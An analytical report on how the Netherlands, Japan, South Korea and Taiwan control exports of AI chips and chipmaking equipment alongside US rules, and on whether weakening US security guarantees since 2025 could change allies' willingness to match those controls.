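# Allied cooperation on AI chip export controls as US security guarantees weaken

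## Which countries control the AI chip supply chain, and how export controls reach it

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software, technology or services abroad, or to named buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used such laws to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, from China. It cannot do this alone, because firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make machines, chips and memory that have few or no substitutes, and Chinese buyers turned away by American suppliers can try to buy from them instead. All four rely on American military protection, by treaty or, in Taiwan's case, by practice. Would they keep adopting national controls with the same practical effect as the US ones if they trusted that protection less?

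In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said she had to be sure that China "can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". Allen and Goldston (2025) quote her in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a survey of allied law for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They conclude that the allies have fewer legal tools than the United States, but generally enough to restrict advanced chips and chipmaking equipment if they choose to. So when an ally's controls fall short of the American ones, a missing law is seldom the only reason, because enforcement capacity and political will also matter.

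### From design to packaging

American companies such as Nvidia lead the design of AI processors, using specialised software, and then pay another company to make the chips.

Chipmakers build circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. ASML needs optical components from the German firm Carl Zeiss, which gives the German government some leverage. The next most advanced machines, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), project light through a film of water. Japan also makes these machines, and its government added them to the national control list in July 2023, according to a footnote in the regulations of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry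 and Security (BIS).

Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films on the wafer, etch them away and inspect the result. American and Japanese companies, including Tokyo Electron, sell much of this equipment. Japan makes many kinds of machine, and listed 23 types when it extended its export controls in 2023. China accounted for around half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024, according to Allen and Goldston. American tools are so common in the world's chip factories that BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) contains a presumption that every integrated circuit has passed through at least one of them.

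Fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan. According to Allen and Goldston, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. A competitor elsewhere would still have to buy the same Dutch, Japanese and American machines.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. South Korea dominates this step. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50 percent of worldwide HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). The ranking of the two Korean firms is not stable. SK hynix had 64 percent a year earlier, and the investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook it in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against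 $7.6 billion. That estimate is rough, since Bernstein worked from regional export statistics, according to the iNews24 report *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The combined Korean share moved less, from 79 percent in the first quarter to 83 percent in the second. In DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, Samsung had 37.8 percent of third-quarter revenue, SK hynix 28.7 percent and Micron 20.6 percent, according to TrendForce figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

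The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and its memory stacks in a single unit, ready for testing. Taiwan is also strong in packaging, through TSMC and the ASE Group. A case that Allen and Goldston describe shows how much of the chain Taiwan can supply. A research institute funded by the Taiwanese government found that Bitmain, a Chinese company, had designed and built controlled AI chips using TSMC's factories, ASE's packaging and Taiwanese engineers who worked remotely without moving to China.

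Of the four countries, the Netherlands has the clearest power to stop production of the most advanced chips by withholding one product, because it is home to the only supplier of EUV machines. Taiwan is close behind. A firm with a large market share can still be replaceable, however. Samsung gained 12 percentage points of the HBM market in a single quarter, so buyers can evidently switch between memory suppliers, and one of the three is American.

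### Four kinds of control, and who has them

BIS runs US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Allen and Goldston divide the controls that concern AI into four kinds.

- **By listed item.** The government describes a product by its technical features, and exporters need a licence to send it to the destinations covered. In October 2022 BIS added high-performance chips and some of the equipment for making them.
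- **By end user.** The government names the buyer. The American version is the Entity List, which includes Huawei and the Chinese memory maker YMTC.
- **By end use.** An otherwise uncontrolled item needs a licence if the buyer will use it for certain purposes. For the United States these were weapons of mass destruction until October 2022, when BIS added the production of advanced chips in China.
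- **On services.** The control applies to people's work, even when no controlled goods change hands. BIS (2022) told "U.S. persons", meaning both individuals and firms, that they need a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China. Installing or repairing a machine can count as support, and chip factories depend on regular maintenance.

Technical thresholds go out of date quickly. BIS first defined advanced DRAM as memory with features of 18 nanometres or less. Manufacturers could make much denser memory by stacking it, without shrinking its features to that size, and the definition did not cover HBM at all. In December 2024 BIS replaced the definition with limits on memory cell area and memory density.

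A country that controls only listed items leaves gaps that the other kinds of control would close. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for shipments of certain chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms then legally moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which defeated much of the purpose of the licences. The United States made a different mistake. For years it blocked chip sales to customers with open ties to the Chinese military but allowed sales to commercial buyers, and shell companies bought chips for the military. The 2022 rules therefore applied to China as a whole.

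Allied export control laws cover listed items fairly broadly but have few controls on buyers, uses and services. The table shows what Allen and Goldston found in March 2025.

| | Listed items | End users | End uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Own list; can single out China | Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction (WMD); military; advanced chip production in China | WMD; support for advanced chip production in China |
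| Netherlands (EU law) | EU list plus national additions | None; requires sanctions | WMD; some military uses; cyber-surveillance | WMD; some military uses |
| Japan | International lists plus national additions | List for WMD concerns | WMD | WMD |
| South Korea | International lists; 2024 amendment may allow more | List from UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
| Taiwan | Lists modelled on EU law; 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Own entity list | WMD | None in export control law |

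Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, but the EU cannot compel them to restrict AI chips. The Netherlands has used Article 9 repeatedly, and in January 2025 it announced that it would extend its controls to measuring and testing equipment from 1 April. Japan bases its controls on a 1949 foreign trade act. Also in January 2025, it announced plans to list 21 more items and added 42 entities to its end-user list.

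South Korea had less freedom to set its own controls because its law tied the control list to the international regimes. An amendment of August 2024 added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which may let the country adopt controls agreed by a smaller group of countries. By March 2025, it had not used the amendment to control advanced chip technology. South Korea and Taiwan also protect chip technology through laws outside export control. South Korea requires its companies to get approval before exporting listed "national core technologies", and Taiwan screens investment in China and travel there by staff in sensitive fields.

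Two countries can control the same item and still treat exporters very differently. The United States has generally reviewed applications to sell controlled chips to China under a presumption of denial, which in practice is a ban. Japan reportedly did not adopt that presumption for its 2023 equipment controls, and the Dutch government describes its policy as "country-neutral", with each application decided case by case. BIS loosened US practice in January 2026 by moving Nvidia's H200 and less advanced processors to case-by-case review, according to *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese exporters.

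### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot do this work

Most items on allies' export control lists come from international regimes, especially the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members agree on a common list of military and dual-use goods, then apply it through national law. Wassenaar succeeded CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc.

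Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list requires the consent of every member, and members can usually do so only once a year. Allen and Goldston estimate that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Russia is a member, and the European Commission has complained that it blocked important controls on emerging technologies. Since the invasion of Ukraine, few expect Russia to help restrict China's access to chips. Under its founding document, the arrangement also "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out controls aimed at China. Even if members agreed to list an item, each government would still decide for itself which licences to grant and could approve every application from a Chinese buyer.

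Taiwan is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and copies its control lists voluntarily. Some members have tried a workaround that specialists call "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded governments adopt the same new controls nationally without waiting for Russia to agree. The Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Italy introduced their own controls in the two years before March 2025. This is faster, but each government must choose to take part and can later stop.

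### How US law applies to a machine built abroad

Washington can also act without an ally's consent, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) bind some companies and transactions outside the United States. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item is "subject to the EAR" when BIS claims authority over it. Whether that item also needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

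The de minimis rule can bring a foreign product under US law because of its American content. Under BIS's formula, the exporter calculates what percentage of the finished product's value comes from controlled US content, which in most cases means the parts and software that would themselves need a licence for the product's destination. For most destinations, including China, the product is subject to the EAR if that share is above 25 percent. The threshold is 10 percent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and zero for some products.

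The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) depends on how a product was made, not on value. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign item can fall under US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a direct product. Hamamoto stresses that a Japanese tool counts if its makers relied on the specified American technology. A product with no American parts may therefore still require an American licence. The rule has eleven versions, each with its own products, destinations or buyers. Most of those that concern chips and chipmaking equipment apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, where the item is going or who is involved.

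In December 2024 BIS added two versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. One covers certain advanced machines bound for China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment for particular companies on the Entity List, 16 of them as of October 2026. Both apply even if only a component of the machine was made in a plant that uses American-derived tools. BIS presumes that every chip comes from such a plant, so if a machine contains even one chip, the exporter must treat it as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Allen and Goldston read this as treating effectively all chips as American in origin.

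BIS paired the new rules with an exemption for selected allies. Under the version that covers machines bound for China, a company located in one of 33 named countries needs no US licence unless it or its parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed destination. The list as of December 2025, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, includes the Netherlands, Germany and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. Hamamoto still counted 33 countries in October 2026. BIS said it exempted these countries because their governments belong to the international regimes and have the legal authority to control the equipment. South Korea also belongs to the regimes, but US officials judged that it lacked equivalent controls. A country outside the list can obtain the same treatment for its exporters by adopting such controls.

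In a hypothetical case, a South Korean company sells an etching machine to a chip factory in China for $10 million. The first of the December 2024 rules covers this type of machine, and this one contains American pumps and sensors worth $400,000 that would need a US licence on their own.

1. The American content comes to 400,000 ÷ 10,000,000 × 100 = 4 percent. This is below 25 percent, so the ordinary de minimis rule does not apply.
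2. The machine also contains a controller chip worth a few dollars. A Taiwanese factory made the chip with American-derived tools, and this brings the machine within the product scope of the FDPR.
3. The company knows that the machine is going to China. The machine is therefore subject to the EAR.
4. South Korea is not among the 33 exempt countries. Unless Seoul has adopted equivalent controls, the company needs a licence from BIS, in addition to any that Korean law requires.

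If the controller chip had come from the United States, the sale could have failed at step 1, because BIS also set the de minimis level at zero for these machines when they contain a listed US-origin chip. If the seller were Dutch and shipped from the Netherlands, with everything else unchanged, this rule would not require an American licence, and the Dutch government would decide whether the machine could go to China. If the Dutch firm's Malaysian subsidiary shipped it instead, the exemption would not apply, because Malaysia is not on the list.

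US controls on one group of lithography machines depend even more on allied policy. BIS applies a zero de minimis level to these machines when a buyer will use them to make certain advanced chips, "unless the country from which the foreign-made item was first exported" has put the machine on a control list. An ally that lists the machine decides for itself whether to allow the export. As the rule is worded, the zero level would apply again if the ally later removed the machine from its list. The MATCH Act, a US bill of April 2026, would go further by giving allies a deadline to match US equipment controls.

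The rules for finished AI chips leave allies less discretion. According to Hamamoto, the version of the FDPR that covers these chips has no exemption for shipments from Japan. Since December 2024, the same list entry has also included HBM, so US restrictions apply to South Korean HBM even when it ships from South Korea. The Netherlands and Japan, which mainly supply equipment, therefore have more say over restrictions on their exports than South Korea and Taiwan do.

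Companies have reason to comply with American controls on foreign goods, but the controls don't always work. Violations can be expensive; one settlement under the FDPR, over hard disk drives, came to $300 million. TSMC halted its business with Huawei in 2020 because of the controls. Yet in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Allen and Goldston cite reporting that another Chinese company, Xiamen Sophgo, had ordered chips from TSMC and passed them to Huawei.

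## How far US guarantees have weakened, and how that could change an ally's choice

A security guarantee is a US promise, by treaty or by practice, to help defend another country. Its credibility is how likely allies and adversaries think the United States is to keep that promise. They judge this by the treaties it has signed, its troop deployments and military exercises, and what the president says he would do. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the treaties have not changed and deployments have shrunk only a little, but the president's statements have changed much more.

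### What has changed since January 2025

The North Atlantic Treaty covers the Netherlands, and separate treaties cover Japan and South Korea. Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980. None of the treaties commits the United States to go to war automatically. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, for example, requires each member to take "such action as it deems necessary" when another is attacked, so allies have always had to guess what each president would think necessary.

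In April 2026 Trump told Reuters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, as The Jerusalem Post reported. A 2023 law forbids a president to withdraw without congressional approval, but Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to the alliance, thinks the courts could still side with Trump if he tried, according to Axios' *NATO slides into Trump-induced coma* (2026). Several specialists interviewed for NPR in Neuman's *Fallout from the Iran war* (2026) did not expect him to withdraw. But a president can cripple the alliance without leaving it, simply by saying he will not honour its obligations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary*.

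NATO's leaders reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5 at their summit in Ankara in July 2026. The Estonian defence institute ICDS (2026) noted that Trump later dodged a direct question about that commitment. At the summit, he neither announced withdrawals from Europe nor ruled them out, according to *The Ankara Summit*, an analysis by the Polish institute PISM.

US troop numbers have changed less than US rhetoric. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would withdraw 5,000 of the roughly 36,000 US troops in Germany, and attributed the decision to a review of its forces in Europe. But the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had just said that Iran had "humiliated" Washington in peace talks, and Trump had responded by putting the deployment in question. Neuman describes the cut as largely symbolic. Other allies could still conclude from the timing that they may lose US troops if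 they criticize the United States.

The number of US troops assigned to South Korea fell from 23,372 in March 2026 to 22,332 at the end of September, according to *US troop rotations amid ‘strategic flexibility’ push offer Seoul stronger deterrence* (Hwang, 2026). The two governments agreed in 2008 to keep the total at 28,500, and the US command in Korea says that units on temporary rotation make up the difference. Its commander, General Xavier Brunson, argues that rotation gives Washington more options for defending South Korea. Rotation also makes it easier for Washington to withdraw, since ending a rotation attracts less notice than closing a permanent post.

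A bigger shock came on 16 August 2026, hours before the annual Ulchi Freedom Shield exercise with South Korea. Trump ordered the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" joint drills, citing their cost and Seoul's refusal to take part in actions against Iran (Pitas, Lawder and Kim 2026, *Trump orders Pentagon to cut back military exercises with South Korea*). He also called the drills a hostile signal to North Korea, whose leader he expected to meet by the end of the year (Davenport 2026, *Trump Scales Back U.S.-South Korean Military Exercises*). The two militaries cut the exercise by about half, which the Pentagon said did not harm its training objectives.

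Three months earlier, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth had held up South Korea as an example to other partners because of its defence spending (WNYC, *Trump orders Pentagon to scale back joint exercises with South Korea*). In October the two governments postponed their annual security meeting to early 2027, after earlier delays from October to November and then to December. The Pentagon blamed scheduling conflicts. Hegseth instead met his South Korean counterpart for 40 minutes in the Philippines, where they reaffirmed their commitment to a strong combined defence (Bahk, 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*).

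Congress has tried to slow any larger withdrawal. The 2026 defence act, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to assess the effects, consult, and then wait 60 days before it keeps US forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days. The Polish research centre OSW put the number there at around 100,000, so the administration could remove more than 20,000 troops without reaching that threshold. The act also bars spending on cuts to US forces in South Korea below 28,500 unless the administration certifies that the cuts serve the national interest, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump signs annual defense policy bill restricting USFK troop reduction* (2025). The bar lifts only 60 days after that certification, according to Asia News Network's *US Senate approves defence bill reinforcing 28,500-troop baseline in Korea*, which also notes that Congress had not passed such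 a limit for five years. A House draft of the 2027 act repeats both troop thresholds.

These restrictions can delay troop cuts but not prohibit them, because the administration itself issues the required certification. They also cover troop numbers, not exercises. Congress fully funded the exercises with South Korea in the same act, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Countering Other Adversaries Legislative Summary*, but Trump was able to halve one with a social media post.

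The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, released in December 2025, says Europe should take "primary responsibility for its own defense". It also calls on Japan and South Korea to spend more on protecting the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. A critical article from the Korea Economic Institute of America, *A National Security Strategy of Retreat Leaves Asia to Manage the Consequences*, says the strategy does not mention the defence of Japan and South Korea themselves. The strategy is firmer on Taiwan. It calls deterring a conflict there a priority and repeats that the United States "does not support" any unilateral change to the status quo, but adds that the American military "cannot, and should not have to, do this alone". The Pentagon's strategy, which followed in January 2026, does not name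 Taiwan, according to Steptoe's *The Indo-Pacific's Position in US Defense Priorities*.

One sentence in the White House strategy bears directly on chips. It offers US help to countries that take more responsibility for security in their regions and "align their export controls with ours". The possible rewards include better commercial treatment, shared technology and defence procurement, but not a firmer promise of defence.

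After the Greenland dispute, the Dutch government could no longer take it for granted that the United States would leave its allies' territory alone. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced tariffs of 10 percent on eight European allies, including the Netherlands. The rate would rise to 25 percent later in the year unless the United States secured a deal to buy Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Trump demands immediate talks to buy Greenland*. Four days later he dropped the tariffs, hours after withdrawing a threat to use force, Fortune (2026) reported. David Perry of the Canadian Global Affairs Institute told Neuman that by then NATO was "doing military planning against a potential contingency involving the United States". Before the Ankara summit, Trump repeated his threat to take control of Greenland.

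The record for Japan is mixed. In a February 2025 joint statement, Trump and Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, confirmed that the defence treaty covers the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. A month later, Trump complained to reporters that the United States had to protect Japan but Japan did not have to protect the United States.

The US has long left open whether its forces would fight for Taiwan, a policy specialists call strategic ambiguity. Joe Biden said several times as president that they would. Trump returned to ambiguity, and when asked in a television interview in November 2025, he said, "You'll find out if it happens". The following month his administration announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion, the largest package until then. Congress also authorised money for Taiwan's security in the 2026 defence act, according to the House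 Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Highlights*. Trump has therefore promised Taiwan less than Biden did while selling it more weapons, and it is hard to call that a simple retreat.

### Whether people still expect American help

Polls in Taiwan on whether the United States would help against a Chinese attack give very different results depending on the question. In October 2024, before Trump's return, a military think tank in Taipei found that 52.6 percent of respondents expected the United States to send troops if China attacked. More than 70 percent expected at least indirect help, such as weapons, medicine and food, as Taiwan News reported. In April 2026, the Democracy Foundation, also in Taipei, found that 57 percent did not believe the United States would send troops and so risk direct conflict with mainland China. Less than a quarter believed it would help militarily, according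 to The Star's *Trump effect?* (2026).

The figures from these two polls, 53 percent and below 25 percent, are hard to compare because different organisations ran them. If the second poll's question mentioned the risk of war with China, that alone would have lowered its figure. Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?* surveyed 1,195 Taiwanese voters in the same month and found that support for the United States had stayed fairly stable since the previous year, though voters of all parties worried that US involvement in the Middle East would reduce its ability to help Taiwan. But voters can support the United States without expecting it to fight. Stanford's APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* covers that expectation more directly. In its undated survey, more than half of respondents still thought the United States would use force, but confidence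 had dropped with the change in US leadership and varied widely by party. Taiwanese confidence has probably fallen, but nobody has measured well by how much.

In an *Asahi Shimbun* postal survey published in April 2025, 77 percent of Japanese respondents doubted that the United States would protect Japan in a military emergency, while 15 percent believed it would. Constanze Stelzenmüller of the Brookings Institution told Neuman that German opinion of the United States had been "plummeting", though general favourability is a loose measure of whether people expect the United States to defend them.

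For the Netherlands and South Korea, the behaviour of governments is a better guide than such general opinion. NATO's European members and Canada raised core defence spending by about a fifth in 2025, or almost $140 billion, according to PISM. Trump had demanded the increase and Russia had given them reason for it, but Douglas Lute, another former US ambassador to NATO, told Neuman that they were also buying "some insurance" against trends in American politics. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, responded to the shortened drills by telling his cabinet that the country must also prepare for the worst case, according to Davenport.

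Some polling suggests that the American public does not favor a retreat. In a survey by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute, 70 percent of Americans supported military action if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, including 75 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that 71 percent said Taiwan's semiconductor production made them more likely to support a commitment to defend the island. Taiwan's place in the chip supply chain therefore helps sustain its US guarantee. However, public support does not bind a president, and officials rather than the public grant export licences in all of these countries.

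### Five reasons to match US controls

Whether weaker US guarantees affect an ally's chip export controls depends on why the ally matches US controls. There are five plausible explanations, and they imply different responses when US protection becomes doubtful.

An ally may match US export controls in exchange for protection, giving up sales to China because it expects Washington to defend it. If so, an ally that trusts the US guarantee less should match fewer controls. It would probably first stop matching those that cost its companies the most, or ask for a firmer commitment before adopting new ones.

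An ally may also fear China for its own reasons. Advanced chips help to run weapons, surveillance and cyber operations, and a government that expects to face those has grounds to restrict the chips whatever Washington thinks. In that case, doubt about American help should leave controls in place or even lead the ally to tighten them, because it would face a better-armed China with less support. This effect should be stronger in Taiwan and Japan than in the Netherlands, which is far from China. A January 2026 survey gives this some support. Just over half of Taiwanese respondents said they were moderately or very willing to resist a Chinese attack "at all cost", and the results were about the same when the question assumed that the United States would not help, according to IGCC's *Does Taiwan Have the Will to Defend Itself?*. But a government that expects to face China alone may instead decide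 to placate it, and restricting chip exports would make that harder.

The United States can also use its own law to compel allied companies to comply. The Foreign Direct Product Rule applies to machines made abroad with American technology, and an ally that adopts equivalent controls can keep making the licensing decisions itself. On this account, the ally's trust in the guarantee hardly matters, because its companies will comply as long as they need American parts, software and customers. Distrust would later lead them to try to design American technology out of their products.

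Washington can also offer allies subsidies, contracts, market access or tariff relief in return for cooperation, and the offer in the National Security Strategy is of this kind. An ally with less faith in the guarantee should ask for more. It will also want to know whether Washington might later withdraw what it offered. The Netherlands had been restricting exports of chipmaking machines for years when Trump threatened it with tariffs over Greenland, so its cooperation on chips did not protect it from the threat.

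The last explanation is habit and shared institutions. Officials meet regularly, control lists are already law, and companies have staff who check orders against them. Repealing a control takes effort and attracts attention. Existing controls will probably survive a good deal of distrust, though allies will be slower to adopt new ones. This effect will probably be weaker for chips than for older technologies, because the Wassenaar Arrangement has been unable to act on chips and the newer arrangements have had only a few years to become routine.

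Each of these predicts that doubt will reduce cooperation, leave it unchanged or, where an ally fears China, perhaps strengthen it for the ally's own sake. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) gives a reason why an ally that doubts its protector might cooperate more to please it. The paper argues that every ally fears both abandonment, in which the protector fails to come to its aid, and entrapment, in which the protector drags it into a quarrel that is not its own. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Backing the protector in everything gives it less reason to leave but ties the ally to its disputes, and keeping a distance has the opposite effects.

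Chip controls closely fit Snyder's account of alliances. Matching US controls draws an ally into an economic conflict between Washington and Beijing, while refusing gives Washington a grievance. In Snyder's account, an ally fears abandonment more when it depends heavily on its protector and has less confidence in the protector's commitment. A weakening guarantee would therefore make a dependent ally more willing to follow Washington.

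European dependence on the United States will not end soon. European forces still rely on it for long-range strike weapons, heavy transport and advanced intelligence, and Balkan Devlen of Canada's Macdonald-Laurier Institute told Neuman that replacing such capabilities would take five to ten years. Allied governments have also behaved roughly as Snyder would expect. According to ICDS, one of the Europeans' main unspoken aims at Ankara was to avoid a public argument with the United States. *South Korea and Japan stress 'critical' US alliance* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that after Trump cut the drills in August 2026, Seoul and Tokyo both responded by stressing how much the alliance mattered to them. However, making friendly statements is much easier than giving up half of an industry's foreign sales.

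### When doubt about protection changes the decision

The explanations can all be true at once, and a simple inequality shows how they combine. An ally matches a US control if

P + S + F + M > L + R

where each letter stands for a value to the ally over a year:

- P is the extra protection it expects to gain by matching.
- S is the safety it gains because China has fewer advanced chips.
- F is the cost of the American penalties it avoids.
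- M is what Washington pays, in money or market access.
- L is the value of the sales it loses.
- R is the retaliation it expects from China: the damage multiplied by the chance that it happens.

Habit makes changing course harder, so an ally with existing controls may keep them even when the right side of the inequality is slightly larger. The inequality has no separate variable for habit.

P is easy to misread. It measures the difference that matching makes, and says nothing about how much protection the ally has overall. If the ally thinks there is a chance *m* that the United States would defend it after it matches, and a chance *n* after it refuses, and being defended is worth V, then

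P = (m − n) × V

Suppose, with invented numbers in billions of dollars, that V is 100, S is 2, F is 3 and M is 1. Lost sales are 5. Chinese retaliation would do 16 of damage, and the ally puts the chance of it at 25 percent, so R is 4 and the right side is 9. S, F and M add up to 6, so the ally matches only if P is more than 3. Since V is 100, matching must raise the ally's chance of being defended by more than three percentage points.

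| Situation | Chance of defence if it matches | Chance of defence if it refuses | P | Left side | Right side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm guarantee | 80% | 74% | 6 | 12 | 9 | Match |
| General doubt | 50% | 44% | 6 | 12 | 9 | Match |
| Matching earns little | 50% | 48% | 2 | 8 | 9 | Refuse |
| Refusal is dangerous | 50% | 40% | 10 | 16 | 9 | Match |
| Matching earns little, but penalties rise from 3 to 7 | 50% | 48% | 2 | 12 | 9 | Match |

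Under general doubt, the ally has lost 30 points of confidence in US protection but behaves as before, because it would still lose six points by refusing. It changes its mind when it concludes that Washington will treat it much the same whatever it does about chips. Snyder's frightened ally has an equally weak guarantee but thinks that refusing could lose it the protection that remains. If the penalties are heavy enough, protection no longer affects the choice. With F at 7, the ally would match even if P were zero, by 10 to 9.

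Trump's conduct since 2025 gives allies mixed evidence on whether cooperating on chips earns them protection. He cited Iran when he cut the drills with South Korea, and he put the German deployment in question after a remark by the chancellor. An ally could conclude that he punishes disobedience, which would raise P. But it could just as well conclude that good behaviour earns nothing, because he cut the South Korean drills three months after his defence secretary had praised the country as a model, and partly for the sake of a meeting with Kim Jong Un that had nothing to do with Seoul's conduct. None of these disputes was about export controls, so an ally has to infer how much a refusal on chips would affect its protection.

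The inequality leaves out several things. An ally seldom has to choose between full compliance and refusal, because it can adopt a control but grant most licences, or agree to a control and take two years to implement it. Weaker protection can also raise R as well as lower P, since a country that doubts it has a protector fears Chinese retaliation more. Finally, the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot put a dollar value on being defended. A government may treat even a small chance of losing its protector as unacceptable, and lost sales would then affect its choice far less than the example suggests.

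### What earlier research found

Scholars have studied parts of this problem for decades, mostly through economic sanctions. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin examined 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 to find out when other countries joined the leading one. They cooperated more when the leader accepted significant costs and when an international institution had called for the measures. Martin attributes this to the leader's economic credibility. A country that gives up trade worries that the leader will quietly resume its own, and the leader's costs and the institution's involvement make that less likely. On this view, an ally might pay less attention to US troop numbers than to Washington's approval of American firms' chip sales to China.

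Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) is more relevant to trust. It argues that a government's response to economic pressure depends on how many future disputes it expects with the country applying it. If it expects many, it resists, because conceding now would weaken its position in later disputes. If it expects few, it is more willing to concede. Countries therefore tend to win more concessions by pressuring friends than enemies, although they are more eager to pressure enemies. If disputes such as the one over Greenland lead allies to expect more conflict with Washington, the same threat should win fewer concessions from them. However, Drezner studied governments giving in to sanctions, which is somewhat different from joining controls on a third country.

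In a later article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), Drezner found that sanctions coalitions without the support of an international organisation tend to fail after members have agreed, as they drift back into trading with the target. So the danger for chip controls may be that allies agree to them and then grant export licences too freely, rather than that they openly refuse to take part.

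Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman make the best case that allies' trust in the United States doesn't matter. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they showed how a state with legal power over a network's central points can watch or cut off everyone who depends on the network. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks even though European governments opposed the sanctions. American technology in chip factories gives Washington similar power. But the machines at the centre of this network are partly Dutch and Japanese. Farrell and Newman also expect states that feel exposed to look for ways to avoid depending on a network's central points.

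Research on the reputation of allies is less settled. Douglas Gibler, in *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), found that leaders whose states had broken alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances, which suggests that breaking a commitment to one ally damages a state's reputation with others. Iain Henry disputes the usual inference that allies simply want Washington to be loyal to everyone. In *What Allies Want* (2020), he found that some allies feared a war over Taiwan during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, and that American restraint there reassured them. By this reasoning, Japan will not necessarily lose confidence in Washington because Trump withdraws troops from Germany, and might gain some if it thinks those troops will move to the Pacific.

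*Trading for Security* (Long and Leeds, 2006) found that European allies before the Second World War traded more than other countries when their treaties also contained economic provisions. Allies without such provisions traded about as much as countries with no alliance. If the same holds for export controls, defence commitments support economic cooperation where governments have deliberately linked the two. US defence treaties do not oblige allies to match American export controls, and the White House has so far only offered favours to countries that do.

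Gene Gerzhoy argued in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that the United States used the threat of abandonment to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The case is evidence that fear of abandonment can make an ally comply. But the ally must believe that complying will keep it safe, so the threat is weaker when a president seems likely to withdraw protection anyway.

None of these works measures whether a fall in trust changes what a government licenses for export. Most of the evidence comes from the Cold War or earlier, when no ally sold as much to the Soviet Union as Japan's equipment makers now sell to China. Causes are also hard to separate, because the tariff threat of January 2026 damaged both Dutch trust in American protection and Dutch access to the American market at once, and any later change in Dutch policy could have come from either.

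### Four questions for each case

The best remaining approach is to compare cases in which trust and the other pressures differed, which requires asking the same questions about each case.

1. **What did Washington want?** A demand to list a product is smaller than a demand to refuse every licence for it, or to stop repairing machines already sold.
2. **How firm did its protection look?** The answer should reflect what the ally knew when it decided, and keep treaties, deployments and presidential statements apart.
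3. **What else pushed the ally?** Lost sales, fear of China, the chance of Chinese retaliation, American penalties and payments, and domestic politics can each account for a decision that looks like a response to the guarantee.
4. **What did the ally do?** Licences granted and refused, and goods shipped, are better evidence than announcements.

If an ally loosens its chip export controls after its trust in US guarantees falls, and other pressures stay much the same, it was probably keeping the controls in exchange for US protection. If it instead tightens them at Washington's request, it more likely fears abandonment. If the US also introduced a new penalty in the same months, the timing can't show why the ally changed its controls, and the most useful evidence is what officials said in private at the time.

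## CoCom from 1949 to the 1970s: cooperation with and without American pressure

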